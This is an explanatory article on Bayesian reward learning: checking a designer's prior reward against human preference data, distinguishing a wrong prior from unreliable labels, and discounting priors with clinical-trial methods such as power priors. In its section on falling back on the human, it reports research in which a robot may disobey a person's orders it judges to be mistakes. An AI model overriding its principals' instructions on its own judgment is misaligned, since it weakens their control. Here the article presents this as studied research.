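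Splitting locates a conflict, and a score can identify its type. Yang and colleagues' combined method detected inconsistencies between groups in simulations, and they applied it to a model of influenza severity. A reward learner that collects preferences from several groups could use the same idea to check whether one group or all of them disagree with the prior.

### What breaks with a neural reward model

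In principle, we can apply Box's check to any reward model that can simulate answers. We draw a reward function from the prior, simulate people's choices on the pairs they saw, record a summary such as the number of agreements with the prior reward, and repeat this a few thousand times. But most designers supply a single function without a distribution around it. We can treat that function as a prior with no uncertainty, and Box notes that the check then becomes an ordinary significance test. Because no handwritten reward is exactly right, this test will reject all of them given enough comparisons, including the useful ones.

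Evans and Moshonov's restriction loses most of its value when the reward is a neural network. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and smoothness, there is a short sufficient statistic, which is the chosen option's features minus the other option's, summed over all pairs. A neural network generally has no such summary. The shortest sufficient statistic is then the complete list of answers, so the check reduces to Box's original, which tends to miss conflicts.

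The divergence and the score avoid this problem, but computing them requires fitting a new posterior over the network's weights for every simulated data set. Nott and colleagues (2016) suggest variational methods, which replace the posterior with a simpler distribution that is quicker to fit. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, train a neural network once to produce an approximate posterior for any data set, so each further simulation takes little compute. They designed this for statistical models whose likelihood is hard to calculate, which usually have far fewer unknowns than a reward network has weights.

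The Mahalanobis distance extends the z formula to several unknowns by combining the gaps between prior and data while allowing for their correlations. Adding unknowns on which there is no conflict makes a conflict on the others harder to detect. In Penn's example with two trial outcomes, the z values are 1.68 and −0.16. The first alone has a p-value of 0.09, but the joint p-value is 0.20. Suppose the shuttle's reward had 1,000 independent parameters and the designer was badly wrong about one of them, with a z of −4.9, and right about the rest. The joint p-value would typically be around 0.3. Networks have far more parameters, and the answers provide almost no information about many of them.

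The test can also miss a wrong prior if that prior is very wide. Evans and Moshonov show that as a normal prior gets wider, the p-value approaches 1 whatever the data. Even unlimited data don't help, because z settles at the distance between the truth and the prior mean, measured in prior standard deviations. If the shuttle designer's standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.25, z could not get much beyond −2 in the long run. This is fairly harmless in the shuttle example, since a prior that wide has little influence on the estimate. In a network, though, a vague prior on the weights can still imply definite preferences in situations that nobody has compared, and passing the test doesn't show that those preferences are right.

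Testing the prior reward's predictions is more practical than testing the network's weights. The calibration slope tests them with a single number, and we can apply the z formula to it directly, whatever the size of the network. But the slope misses errors such as the dangerous shortcut, so we also need to check particular kinds of behaviour.

### Monitoring answers as they arrive

These p-values are valid only if we compute them once, after a number of answers fixed in advance. But a reward learner receives answers one at a time and should stop trusting a bad prior as soon as possible. If it computes a p-value after every answer and raises an alarm the first time the value drops below 0.05, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. With normally distributed data and a hypothesis that is exactly true, ten equally spaced looks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 19%, and a hundred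 raise it to 37%. If the looks continue indefinitely, a false alarm will eventually occur. For a prior with some width, the rate levels off once the data outweigh the prior, but by then it is well above 5%.

The p-value also depends on the plan for when to stop collecting feedback. Evans and Moshonov give an example in which two plans lead to the same posterior but different p-values. Suppose the prior treats every probability of choosing the faster ride as equally likely, and 19 passengers choose the slower ride before the 20th chooses the faster one. If the plan was to ask 20 passengers, the p-value is 1. If the plan was to continue until someone chose the faster ride, their formula gives 0.05.

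A running likelihood ratio solves both problems. Before each answer, the prior and some rival each assign a probability to what the person will choose. After the answer, we multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by

rival's probability of the answer / prior's probability of the answer

We can think of the total as a gambler's money. The prior sets the odds, and the gambler bets according to the rival. If the prior's probabilities are correct, every bet is fair, so the expected total stays at 1 however long the game lasts. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that a gambler who plays fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the starting money by c. For a multiple of 20, that is at most a 1 in 20 chance. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence of bets, so the learner can check the total after every answer and stop at any time.

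An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. The total at any moment is an e-value against the prior, so a large total is evidence that the feedback contradicts the prior.

The simplest rival is a coin flip, which gives every answer a probability of 50%. Suppose that we test it against the point prior θ = 1, under which 73% of passengers choose the faster ride:

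- If a passenger chooses the slower ride, we multiply the total by 0.50 / 0.27, or 1.86.
- If a passenger chooses the faster ride, we multiply it by 0.50 / 0.73, or 0.68.

If the prior is right, the average multiplier is 0.27 × 1.86 + 0.73 × 0.68 = 1, so the bet is fair. In fact, 73% of passengers choose the slower ride, so the logarithm of the total rises by an average of 0.73 × 0.62 − 0.27 × 0.38, or about 0.35 nats per comparison. For an alarm at 20 to 1, the logarithm has to reach log 20, or 3.0 nats, which takes about nine comparisons on average. The earliest an alarm can come is after five slower choices in a row.

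The designer's actual prior has a standard deviation of 0.25, and its prediction for each answer should take the previous answers into account. With that change, the total reaches 20 to 1 after about ten comparisons if the answers come in typical proportions. After 50 comparisons it is about 2,800 to 1, compared with tens of millions to 1 for the point prior, because the updated prior gradually predicts the passengers' answers better. Ville's bound now applies to the average over all values of θ the designer considered plausible.

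Using a coin flip as the rival doesn't expose every error, because it only tests whether the prior reward predicts people's choices worse than no information at all. If passengers liked speed half as much as the designer thought (θ = 0.5), the coin flip and the point prior would predict their answers about equally well, and the total would show no clear trend. If passengers liked speed three times as much, the total would fall. If we suspect a sign error, a reversed prior (θ = −1) is a better rival. When passengers' true θ is −1, the total for this rival grows by an average of 0.46 nats per comparison and reaches 20 to 1 after about seven.

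The learner can also build the rival from the answers as they arrive. For a neural reward model, we keep the prior reward fixed and train a second model on the answers received so far. Both models predict each answer before it arrives, and the log of the total is the difference between their accumulated cross-entropy losses. This requires no sufficient statistic, posterior or parameter count. A poorly trained rival delays the alarm but can't increase the rate of false alarms. The guarantee also holds if the learner uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, provided the prior's probabilities are right for each pair. Judging a prior by its successive predictions is an old idea, and Presanis and colleagues mention logarithmic scoring rules, which do this, among the established approaches to prior–data conflict.

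A prior reward that is wrong only in scale will also cause an alarm, although the error may be harmless. To avoid this, we can choose the non-negative slope for the prior that best fits the answers in hindsight, then divide the rival's probability of all the answers by the probability under that slope. This ratio is no larger than it would be with the true slope, so Ville's bound still holds. For the shuttle, the best non-negative slope is typically 0, which treats each answer as a coin flip. Against it, even the correct rival, θ = −1, gains only 0.11 nats per comparison and needs about 27 comparisons to reach 20 to 1. Showing that the designer has the direction wrong at any scale takes three times as many answers as rejecting the designer's specific value.

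### Revising a prior after seeing the data

A strict Bayesian may object to using any of these alarms. A prior should describe what someone believed before seeing the data. If we replace it because the data contradict it, we use the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it, and the posterior no longer has its usual meaning.

Box replies that Bayes' rule gives the conclusions that follow if the model is right, but every model is a provisional guess that someone also has to criticise. Listing several models and computing the probability of each does not replace this criticism, because the probabilities only compare the models on the list. In Box's example, three models end up with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks almost certain, but a fourth model that nobody thought of might explain the data a thousand times better than the other three together.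 A mixture prior, which combines the designer's prior with a vague alternative from the start, has the same limitation if neither part allows for what is wrong.

Evans and Moshonov are more cautious about how to respond to a conflict. They accept that someone might keep a sincerely held prior despite it, but think that others who rely on the results should know about the conflict. They find it hard to justify simply adjusting the prior until the conflict disappears. They prefer to collect more data, or to compare the conclusions with those from a noninformative prior and ignore the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. For the shuttle, the difference clearly matters, because the two priors lead to estimates of +0.24 and −1, which imply opposite driving styles.

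For Nott and colleagues (2019), the right response to a conflict depends on its cause. In their example, researchers base a prior on an earlier experiment, investigate when a conflict appears, and discover that someone had misreported the earlier data. Nobody would object to correcting the prior in that case. Similarly, an engineer investigating a conflict in reward design might find a minus sign missing from the code. Nott and colleagues admit that most cases are less clear, but argue that people routinely revise the rest of a model after checking it against data, and that they should be equally free to revise the prior.

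A learner running on its own can't investigate like this, so it needs a rule in advance. Nott and colleagues describe a proposal by Evans and Jang to prepare a series of increasingly weak priors before seeing any data, then move along it only as far as necessary to avoid a conflict. Evans and Jang measure a prior's weakness by how many fewer conflicts it would produce than the original. The choice of prior still depends on the data, but only through a rule that people could examine beforehand.

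For the shuttle, the designer might prepare three priors, all centred on +1, with standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the designer's original beliefs were right, the second prior would produce 92% fewer conflicts than the first at the 0.05 level with 50 answers. With the passengers' actual answers, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the prior | z after 50 comparisons | p-value | Posterior mean of θ |
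|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −4.9 | 0.0000008 | +0.24 |
| 0.5 | −3.4 | 0.0007 | −0.42 |
| 1 | −1.9 | 0.06 | −0.82 |

The learner would reject the first two priors and choose the third, which has the right sign and comes close to the true value of −1. This doesn't completely answer the objection, because the learner uses the same 50 answers to select the prior and then update it, and the usual posterior interval doesn't account for the selection. A designer who needs a trustworthy interval can use one batch of comparisons to choose the prior and a fresh batch to update it, though this requires more labelling.

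## Telling a wrong prior from unreliable feedback

A conflict test can establish that the passengers' answers don't fit the designer's prior, but it can't tell us which of the two to doubt. When most of the 50 passengers choose the slower shuttle, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The prior reward is wrong, and passengers dislike speed.
- The labels are wrong. Passengers may have clicked carelessly or misread the question, or the software may have swapped the buttons.
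- The model of how people choose is wrong. Passengers like speed, but the fast clips end just before a busy crossing, and people react to what they expect to happen next.
- The learner can't represent the true reward. Passengers dislike harsh braking, which is more common on fast rides, and the reward has no term for it.

The learner should discount the prior in the first case and the answers in the second. The third case needs a different choice formula, and the fourth needs a new term in the reward.

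### Honest and inverted labels

To allow for unreliable people, we can add a reliability parameter β to the choice formula:

P(faster preferred) = σ(β × θ)

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses values of β from −1 to 1. A person with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with β = −1 systematically gives the opposite answer. The formula depends only on the product of β and θ. If passengers dislike speed (θ = −1) and answer honestly (β = 1), they choose the faster ride 27% of the time. The figure is also 27% if they like speed (θ = +1) and something inverts their labels (β = −1), so no number of answers can separate the two explanations.

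We can rule out ordinary carelessness. If passengers like speed and some of them answer at random, they will still choose the faster ride more than half the time. Even if all 50 tossed a coin, the chance of 13 or fewer choosing the faster ride would be about 1 in 2,000. So if the designer's prior is right, something systematic must have skewed the answers, though not necessarily by inverting them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if people can also lean toward a default option, then for any reward and any choice probabilities, some set of defaults makes the two consistent. In the shuttle example, θ = +1 and a default that adds 2 points to the slower ride again give a 27% chance of choosing the faster one.

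A Bayesian learner settles such ties with its prior, which is a problem if the prior is what we doubt. The more confident the prior, the more readily the learner attributes unexpected answers to inverted labels. Suppose the learner starts with the designer's prior, N(1, 0.25²), and a 1% chance that the labels are inverted. The designer expected about 36 of the 50 passengers to choose the faster ride, and inverting their answers gives almost exactly that number. The answers are therefore about 560,000 times more likely under inversion than under honest labelling, and the learner becomes 99.98% sure that the labels are inverted. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.25, the factor is only about 6, and the chance of inversion rises from 1% to 6%.

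### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. So even knowing what a person would do in every situation would not rule out any reward function.

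Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much in telling a wrong prior from unreliable feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the reversals cancel, and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest, such as that a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.

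The theorem holds only for programming languages that can express operations like negation briefly, because program length depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture. Reward learning can still work, but it needs some assumption about people that we can't derive from their behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

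For the shuttle, it's enough to assume that most passengers press the button for the ride they like. Recent methods for noisy labels rely on a similar assumption. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own weight, the probability that its label matches the true preference. Because there are as many weights as comparisons, the reward would be undetermined if most comparisons were unreliable.

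*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) estimates a trust score for each expert and reverses the answers of experts whose score is negative. In its model too, reversing the reward and all the trust scores together leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Which of the two solutions training reaches depends on the initial reward, and a reliable majority of experts steers it to the right one. A learner that starts from a reversed prior reward could therefore end up reversing the honest experts' answers.

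### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare the total reward in two clips. Knox and colleagues compared this with a formula based on regret. If V(s) is the most reward an agent could still collect from situation s, and the environment has no randomness, then

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

The formulas give different rankings for a car that is speeding toward a wall but hasn't hit it yet and one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because it hasn't lost any so far. The second has much lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

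Knox and colleagues taught people the reward function of a delivery game, expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Predicting these preferences from regret gave an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. The reward function was correct by design, so a wrong reward could not explain the gap between the two formulas. A conflict test that relies on total reward could treat such a gap as evidence against a correct prior.

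A wrong prior can also go undetected. If the clips in each pair are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices, but it can give an agent a reason never to finish its task. A prior with this error would pass any test based on the total rewards of equally long clips.

We can also be wrong about which options people were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

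In simulated grid worlds, Freedman and colleagues had a robot infer a person's reward from demonstrations while it was wrong about which demonstrations the person could choose from. The median loss from this mistake was zero, but the average depended on the type of mismatch. When the best demonstration was unavailable to the person but the robot's assumed set included everything the person could do, the average loss was 0.23. When the assumed set also left out some of the person's options, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person chose their best available option, which was the worst in the assumed set, so the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

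Comparisons are less exposed to this error because the learner has a record of which two clips it showed. But a designer's prior can contain the same error. If the shuttle's designer inferred from express bookings that passengers like speed, and the booking page never showed the slower service, this error would explain why the prior is reversed.

### Situational confidence

A robot can estimate the reliability parameter instead of fixing it in advance, and learn less from people when the estimate is low. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for robots that people correct by pushing them. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot's reward has no term for distance from people, but the push also moves the arm closer to the table, so the robot wrongly learns to stay near the table.

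*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations and called β the robot's situational confidence. β ranges from 0 upward, and the robot updates its beliefs about β and the reward weights together. β is high for any set of weights that explains what the person did, and if no set does, β is low for all of them. At β = 0, every set of weights predicts the person's behaviour equally well, so the robot keeps its prior over the weights.

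In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward model had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

- When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights.
- When people tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which the robot had no term for, its confidence was low for all weights.
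- From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then became confident in the wrong explanation.

For corrections, the robot estimates β by comparing the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A sideways shove that happens to lower the arm takes more effort than lowering it requires, so β is low. In a study with 12 more people, the robot either used this estimate or treated every push as meaningful. Using the estimate significantly reduced the error in the final behaviour when people corrected a feature the robot had no term for (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when they corrected one it did have a term for. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimate, though they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task.

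These were small studies with a handful of features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human behaviour. A flexible reward model makes the problem worse, because it can usually fit a few inputs.

The method also discounts the person's answers, which is wrong if the prior is at fault. Suppose the shuttle's learner starts out thinking passengers are equally likely to be reliable (β = 1) or answering at random (β = 0). After 50 answers, random answering fits the data about 2,800 times better than reliable answering under the designer's prior. The learner is 99.96% sure the answers are meaningless, and its estimate of θ stays at +1.00. The estimate takes about 230 answers to change sign, compared with about 70 for an ordinary Bayesian learner.

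The robot-arm experiments avoided this problem. The demonstration study gave every set of weights the same prior probability, and the corrections study measured effort, which doesn't depend on the robot's prior. A firm, efficient push against the prior therefore counts as reliable. In that study, the robot started with incorrect weights, and people could correct them when the robot had the relevant feature. Preference learning has no equivalent signal, because clicking on one of two clips takes the same effort whatever the person means by it.

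A robot with low confidence can also ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person moves the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above the laptop to a safe distance. In a simulated study, 12 people taught three features with ten of these movements each. The resulting rewards were more accurate than those a standard method learned from expert demonstrations. However, the researchers told participants which feature to teach, and in practice someone who corrects a robot may not know what it is missing.

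### Falling back on the human

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, choose the opposite fallback. Their robot infers a reward from a person's orders and may disobey an order that looks like a mistake. It earns at least as much reward as a blindly obedient robot if its model is right, but can do worse if the model is missing features.

Their test for missing features uses a robot that starts without a prior and picks the reward that makes the orders most likely. Such a robot can almost always find a reward that makes a single order optimal, so it should agree with nearly every order it considers alone. The robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how many it would have followed had it considered each one alone. If the share is well below 100%, the robot concludes that its model is probably wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot earned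 more reward than one without the test when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

This test doesn't work directly on a learner with a strong prior. A single order to slow down barely moves the shuttle's estimate of θ, so the shuttle would disobey even if it had all the right features. But we can run a second copy without the prior. If the copy predicts new answers well and the original doesn't, the prior is the most likely cause. If neither does, the cause is more likely to be careless answers, a missing feature or the wrong choice formula. For the shuttle, the copy would reach a loss of about 0.58 on new answers, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The answers therefore clearly contain a pattern, though the copy would predict equally well if the labels were inverted.

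Removing the prior also makes the learner less sensitive to errors in β. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β only rescales the prior-free estimate, so the robot acts the same way. With a prior, β determines how much the answers count. With the correct β, the shuttle's estimate after 100 answers is about −0.2. If the learner assumes choices are half as sensitive to reward as they really are, the estimate is about +0.2, and the shuttle speeds up.

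### Checks that can separate the causes

A few extra questions can tell us more than many additional answers of the same kind.

Repeating a question to the same person shows how much of the variation in answers is noise. If all passengers share θ = −1 and follow the Bradley–Terry model, a passenger's two answers will match 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random clicking. If 27% of passengers firmly like speed and the rest firmly dislike it, the two answers will match almost every time. Single answers pooled across passengers can't distinguish this split from the shared θ. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone can't reveal the mix of different annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

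Judgements on a fixed scale can help too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that asking whether each response exceeds two fixed thresholds is enough to identify its average reward and the spread around that average, and recovers both in a simulation.

Swapping the positions of the two rides exposes a default preference for one side. Suppose passengers like speed, but the option on the left gets a bonus of 2 points. They choose the faster ride 27% of the time when it is on the right and 95% of the time when it is on the left.

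A second group of labellers can expose individual mistakes, but agreement between groups proves little if both use the same faulty interface. The check is more informative if the second group uses different software or answers a differently worded question.

**Questions with known answers** can detect inversion. Suppose honest passengers prefer a safe ride to one that ends in a collision 95% of the time. Each safe choice favours honest labels over inverted ones by 19 to 1. In the earlier example, the learner's odds were about 5,700 to 1 in favour of inversion. Five safe choices would shift them to more than 400 to 1 in favour of honest labels, if inversion affects every question. Knox and colleagues used such questions to clean their data, removing anyone who preferred driving into a sheep or scored poorly on questions about the task. But the known answers must not involve the disputed feature.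 A designer who is wrong about speed might include "faster is better" as a known answer and then exclude every honest passenger.

**Comparing features** can show whether the prior and the feedback conflict on every feature or only on some. If the shuttle's reward also has a comfort term, we can fit separate calibration slopes for speed and comfort. Inverted labels would make both slopes negative, and careless answers would pull both toward zero. A slope near 1 for comfort and near −1 for speed suggests that the prior's speed term is wrong.

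| Cause | Same person, same question | Known answers | Where the conflict appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior on speed | 61% match | Mostly right | Speed only |
| Random clicking | 50% match | Half right | All features |
| Inverted labels | 61% match | Mostly wrong | All features |
| Wrong choice formula | Above 50% | Mostly right | Certain kinds of clip |
| Missing feature | Above 50% | Mostly right | Pairs that differ in that feature |

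The last two causes are the hardest to distinguish from a wrong prior. We can test for a missing braking term by showing people pairs that differ in speed but not in braking and seeing whether the conflict disappears. We can test the choice formula by comparing how well different formulas predict new answers, as Knox and colleagues did. We can also look for cycles. If clear majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits their answers under the Bradley–Terry model, whatever the prior.

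The experiments support only parts of this procedure. Bobu and colleagues' robots could often detect a missing feature, and Milli and colleagues' test worked in simulation, but neither experiment tested whether a reversed prior can be told apart from unreliable labellers. The percentages in the table are calculated from the choice formula, and real passengers may depart from it because they remember their first answer or pay more attention to an obvious question.

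## Discounting the prior with a single weight

If those checks suggest that the prior reward is wrong, the learner still has to decide how much of it to keep. Clinical-trial statisticians have faced the same decision about earlier data since the 1970s. In a typical trial, some patients receive a new treatment while others, the controls, receive a placebo or the standard treatment. Often, hundreds of other people have already received that standard treatment in earlier trials. Statisticians call these people historical controls, and they call using the old results in the new analysis "borrowing".

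Borrowing lets a trial recruit fewer new controls. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial in ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease, in which 24 patients received the drug secukinumab and only 6 received a placebo. The placebo group could be this small because eight earlier trials had measured how such patients respond to a placebo. The smaller group made the trial cheaper, shorter and easier to recruit for.

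### When the old patients differ

Historical controls can also make a treatment look much better than it is. Studies with historical controls suggested that anticoagulant drugs prevented 53% of deaths after a heart attack, but later randomised trials put the figure at 20% (Gore, 1981, *Assessing Clinical Trials*).

Sometimes the reason is easy to find. *Use of Historical Individual Patient Data in Analysis of Clinical Trials* (Golchi, 2020) compares four lung cancer trials. Control patients typically survived for 8 to 10 months in three of them and for 25 months in the fourth, which had recruited only people with less advanced cancer.

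In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions that historical controls should meet:

- They received the same, precisely defined treatment as the new controls.
- They took part in a recent trial with the same entry requirements.
- Doctors evaluated the results in the same way.
- Important patient characteristics, such as age, were similar.
- The same organisation ran both trials, with largely the same investigators.
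- Nothing else suggests that the results should differ.

Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, say that historical data only occasionally meet the conditions exactly. Results can differ even between similar trials. Gore reports that Pocock looked at 19 pairs of consecutive trials that had used the same treatment and found that survival differed at the 2% significance level in four of them. Chance alone would usually produce none or one.

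Choosing old controls by their results adds another bias. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) gives an example of three old trials with response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Leaving out the trial with the 25% rate lowers the average from 20% to 17.5%, which makes a new treatment look better. A method that later discounts conflicting data may remove only part of this bias. A reward designer can make the same mistake by drafting several prior rewards, keeping the one that best fits the existing preferences, and then counting those preferences again as independent evidence.

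### From old patients to a prior reward

In reward learning, the prior reward corresponds to the historical controls, and people's comparisons correspond to the new controls. The error in the prior corresponds to what trial statisticians call drift, a real difference between the old and new patients.

The analogy is exact if someone fitted the prior reward to an earlier set of preferences. It doesn't hold for a handwritten reward, which has no sample size. The shuttle designer's guess counts as 81 comparisons only because the designer chose a standard deviation of 0.25. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same guess would have counted as about 500. The designer therefore has to declare a weight before any method can discount it.

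Pocock's conditions are also harder to apply to a prior reward. We can ask whether the designer had the right passengers and routes in mind, but there are no records to check. A trial also borrows past data only for its control group, so the results for the new treatment come entirely from new patients. A prior reward, however, influences every part of the learned reward, including parts that no comparisons cover.

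### Test-then-pool

The simplest way to limit borrowing is to run a significance test. If the old and new controls don't differ significantly, we pool them as if they came from one trial. Otherwise, we discard the old ones.

In *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014) work through an example with 100 old controls, of whom 65 responded to treatment, and 200 new ones. Testing at the 10% significance level, they pool the two groups if between 109 and 149 of the new controls respond. At 109, the estimated response rate is (109 + 65) / 300, or 58%. At 108, they ignore the old controls and the estimate drops to 108 / 200, or 54%.

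For the shuttle, we can use the z formula from Box's check:

- If |z| is below 1.96, the estimate is the usual posterior mean.
- If |z| is 1.96 or more, the estimate is the passengers' own.

After 50 comparisons z is −4.9, so the learner discards the prior and arrives at −1, the true value. But near the threshold, one passenger's choice can determine whether the learner keeps the prior. If 29 of the 50 choose the faster ride, z is −1.78 and the pooled estimate of θ is 0.71. If 28 do, z is −2.00, so the learner discards the prior and the estimate is 0.24.

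With little data, the test keeps bad priors as well as good ones. The shuttle's learner would keep pooling for about the first five answers. As Gore points out, failing to find a bias doesn't prove there is none.

### The power prior

Instead of keeping or discarding the old data as a whole, we can count each old observation as a fraction of a new one. The power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power α between 0 and 1:

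prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^α × initial prior

The initial prior is usually vague. At α = 1 we pool the old data fully, and at α = 0 we ignore them. In Viele and colleagues' example, α = 0.4 turns 65 responses out of 100 into 26 out of 40, so the old controls keep the same response rate but count as only 40 patients.

The shuttle's prior becomes N(1, 0.25²/α), which is worth 81α comparisons. On the information scale, the prior contributes 16α and the 50 answers contribute about 9.8, so the posterior mean is

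(16α − 9.8) / (16α + 9.8)

This is negative, as it should be, only if α is below about 0.61. It is +0.13 at α = 0.8, −0.10 at α = 0.5 and −0.51 at α = 0.2.

Raising the prior to a fixed power α makes a bad prior easier to overrule, but the discounted prior is still normal, so the posterior mean is still a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate from the answers. With α = 0.4, the prior has 39% of the weight after 50 answers, however wrong it is. If the designer's prior is right, the same power discards information worth about 49 comparisons.

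It is better to choose the power before seeing the conflict. *ECOG E1684* and *E1690* were melanoma trials with inconsistent results. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* describes an analysis of the second that borrowed from the first. A power of 0.4 fitted best and gave markedly different results from 0 or 1. The analysts acknowledge that it would have been more appropriate to specify the analysis in the protocol, before collecting the second trial's data.

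### Learning the power from the data

We can treat the power α as another unknown and give it its own prior. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains why simply multiplying this prior by the formula above causes a problem. Constant factors in a likelihood normally cancel, but here we raise them to the power α, so they affect our conclusions about α.

Suppose we describe the designer's 81 imaginary comparisons by their total, 59 choices of the faster ride, instead of listing them in order. The total contains the same information about θ as the ordered list, but using it multiplies the likelihood by a constant of more than 10¹⁹, so the analysis would favour α = 1 over α = 0 by that additional factor.

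The normalised power prior removes the constant by dividing by

C(α) = ∫ (likelihood of the old data)^α × initial prior dθ

With normal distributions and a flat initial prior, the updated distribution of α is then

p(α | data) ∝ p(α) × N(y; m, s² + s₀²/α)

Here y is the passengers' own estimate and s is its standard error. The designer's prior has mean m and standard deviation s₀, and N(y; m, v) is the height at y of a normal curve with mean m and variance v.

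We might expect perfect agreement to push α toward 1. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, prove that it doesn't. The argument takes only a few steps:

1. If the passengers agree exactly with the designer, y equals m. A normal curve's height at its centre is proportional to 1/√v, so only the variance matters.
2. With unlimited answers, s² shrinks to zero, leaving v = s₀²/α. The height is then proportional to √α.
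3. If every power was equally likely at the start, the updated density is 1.5√α. This is a Beta(3/2, 1) distribution, with a mean of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

The mean started at 0.5, so unlimited data in perfect agreement have raised it by only 0.1. A power of 1 makes exact agreement only twice as likely as a power of 0.25 does. We have only two estimates to compare, however many people contributed to each, and two loosely related estimates can also coincide by chance.

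This happens with real data too. Pawel and colleagues use two trials that compared the same pair of drugs for a bowel infection and found almost identical risk ratios, 1.16 and 1.17, yet the distribution of α barely moved. In the shuttle example, if 50 passengers agreed exactly with the designer, the average power would be 0.57 and the prior would count as about 46 comparisons instead of 81. An initial distribution that favours high powers raises this limit, but then the result depends mostly on the designer's assumptions.

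The method responds better to conflict. With the passengers' actual answers, the average power falls to 0.06 and the estimate of θ is −0.83. Pawel and colleagues still find the response slow, because even with a perfectly precise new estimate, a gap of three prior standard deviations leaves the distribution of α only slightly peaked, at around 0.1.

Large old data sets can instead cause too much discounting. *ANPP* (2024) describes a proof that any discrepancy between the old and new data eventually drives the power to zero, and *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites simulations in which large data sets led to more discounting than the analysts wanted. If the prior reward comes from a large archive of old preferences, a difference too small to affect behaviour could still be statistically clear enough to cause the prior to be discounted.

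### The most likely power

We can also skip the distribution and use the single power that makes the new data most probable. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) credits this empirical-Bayes method to Gravestock and Held. At a given distance from the centre, a normal curve is highest when its variance equals the distance squared. Setting s² + s₀²/α equal to (y − m)² gives

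α = s₀² / ((y − m)² − s²)

If the gap between y and m is smaller than √(s₀² + s²), the power is 1. The learner therefore pools fully when |z| is at most 1 and discounts the prior smoothly beyond that.

For the shuttle after 50 comparisons, α is 0.0625 / (4 − 0.102), or about 0.016. The prior then carries about as much weight as one comparison, and the posterior mean is about −0.95. In this normal model, α never reaches zero. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) shows that it can reach zero with yes-or-no data and a proper initial prior (one whose total probability is 1), if the conflict is strong enough.

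When the data seriously conflict with the prior, the designer's declared confidence doesn't affect the estimate. The formula sets the variance of the discounted prior, s₀²/α, to (y − m)² − s², which doesn't include s₀. If the designer had claimed a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the power α would have been 25 times smaller and the estimate still −0.95. An overconfident designer therefore can't prevent the correction, though declared confidence still matters when the data agree with the prior.

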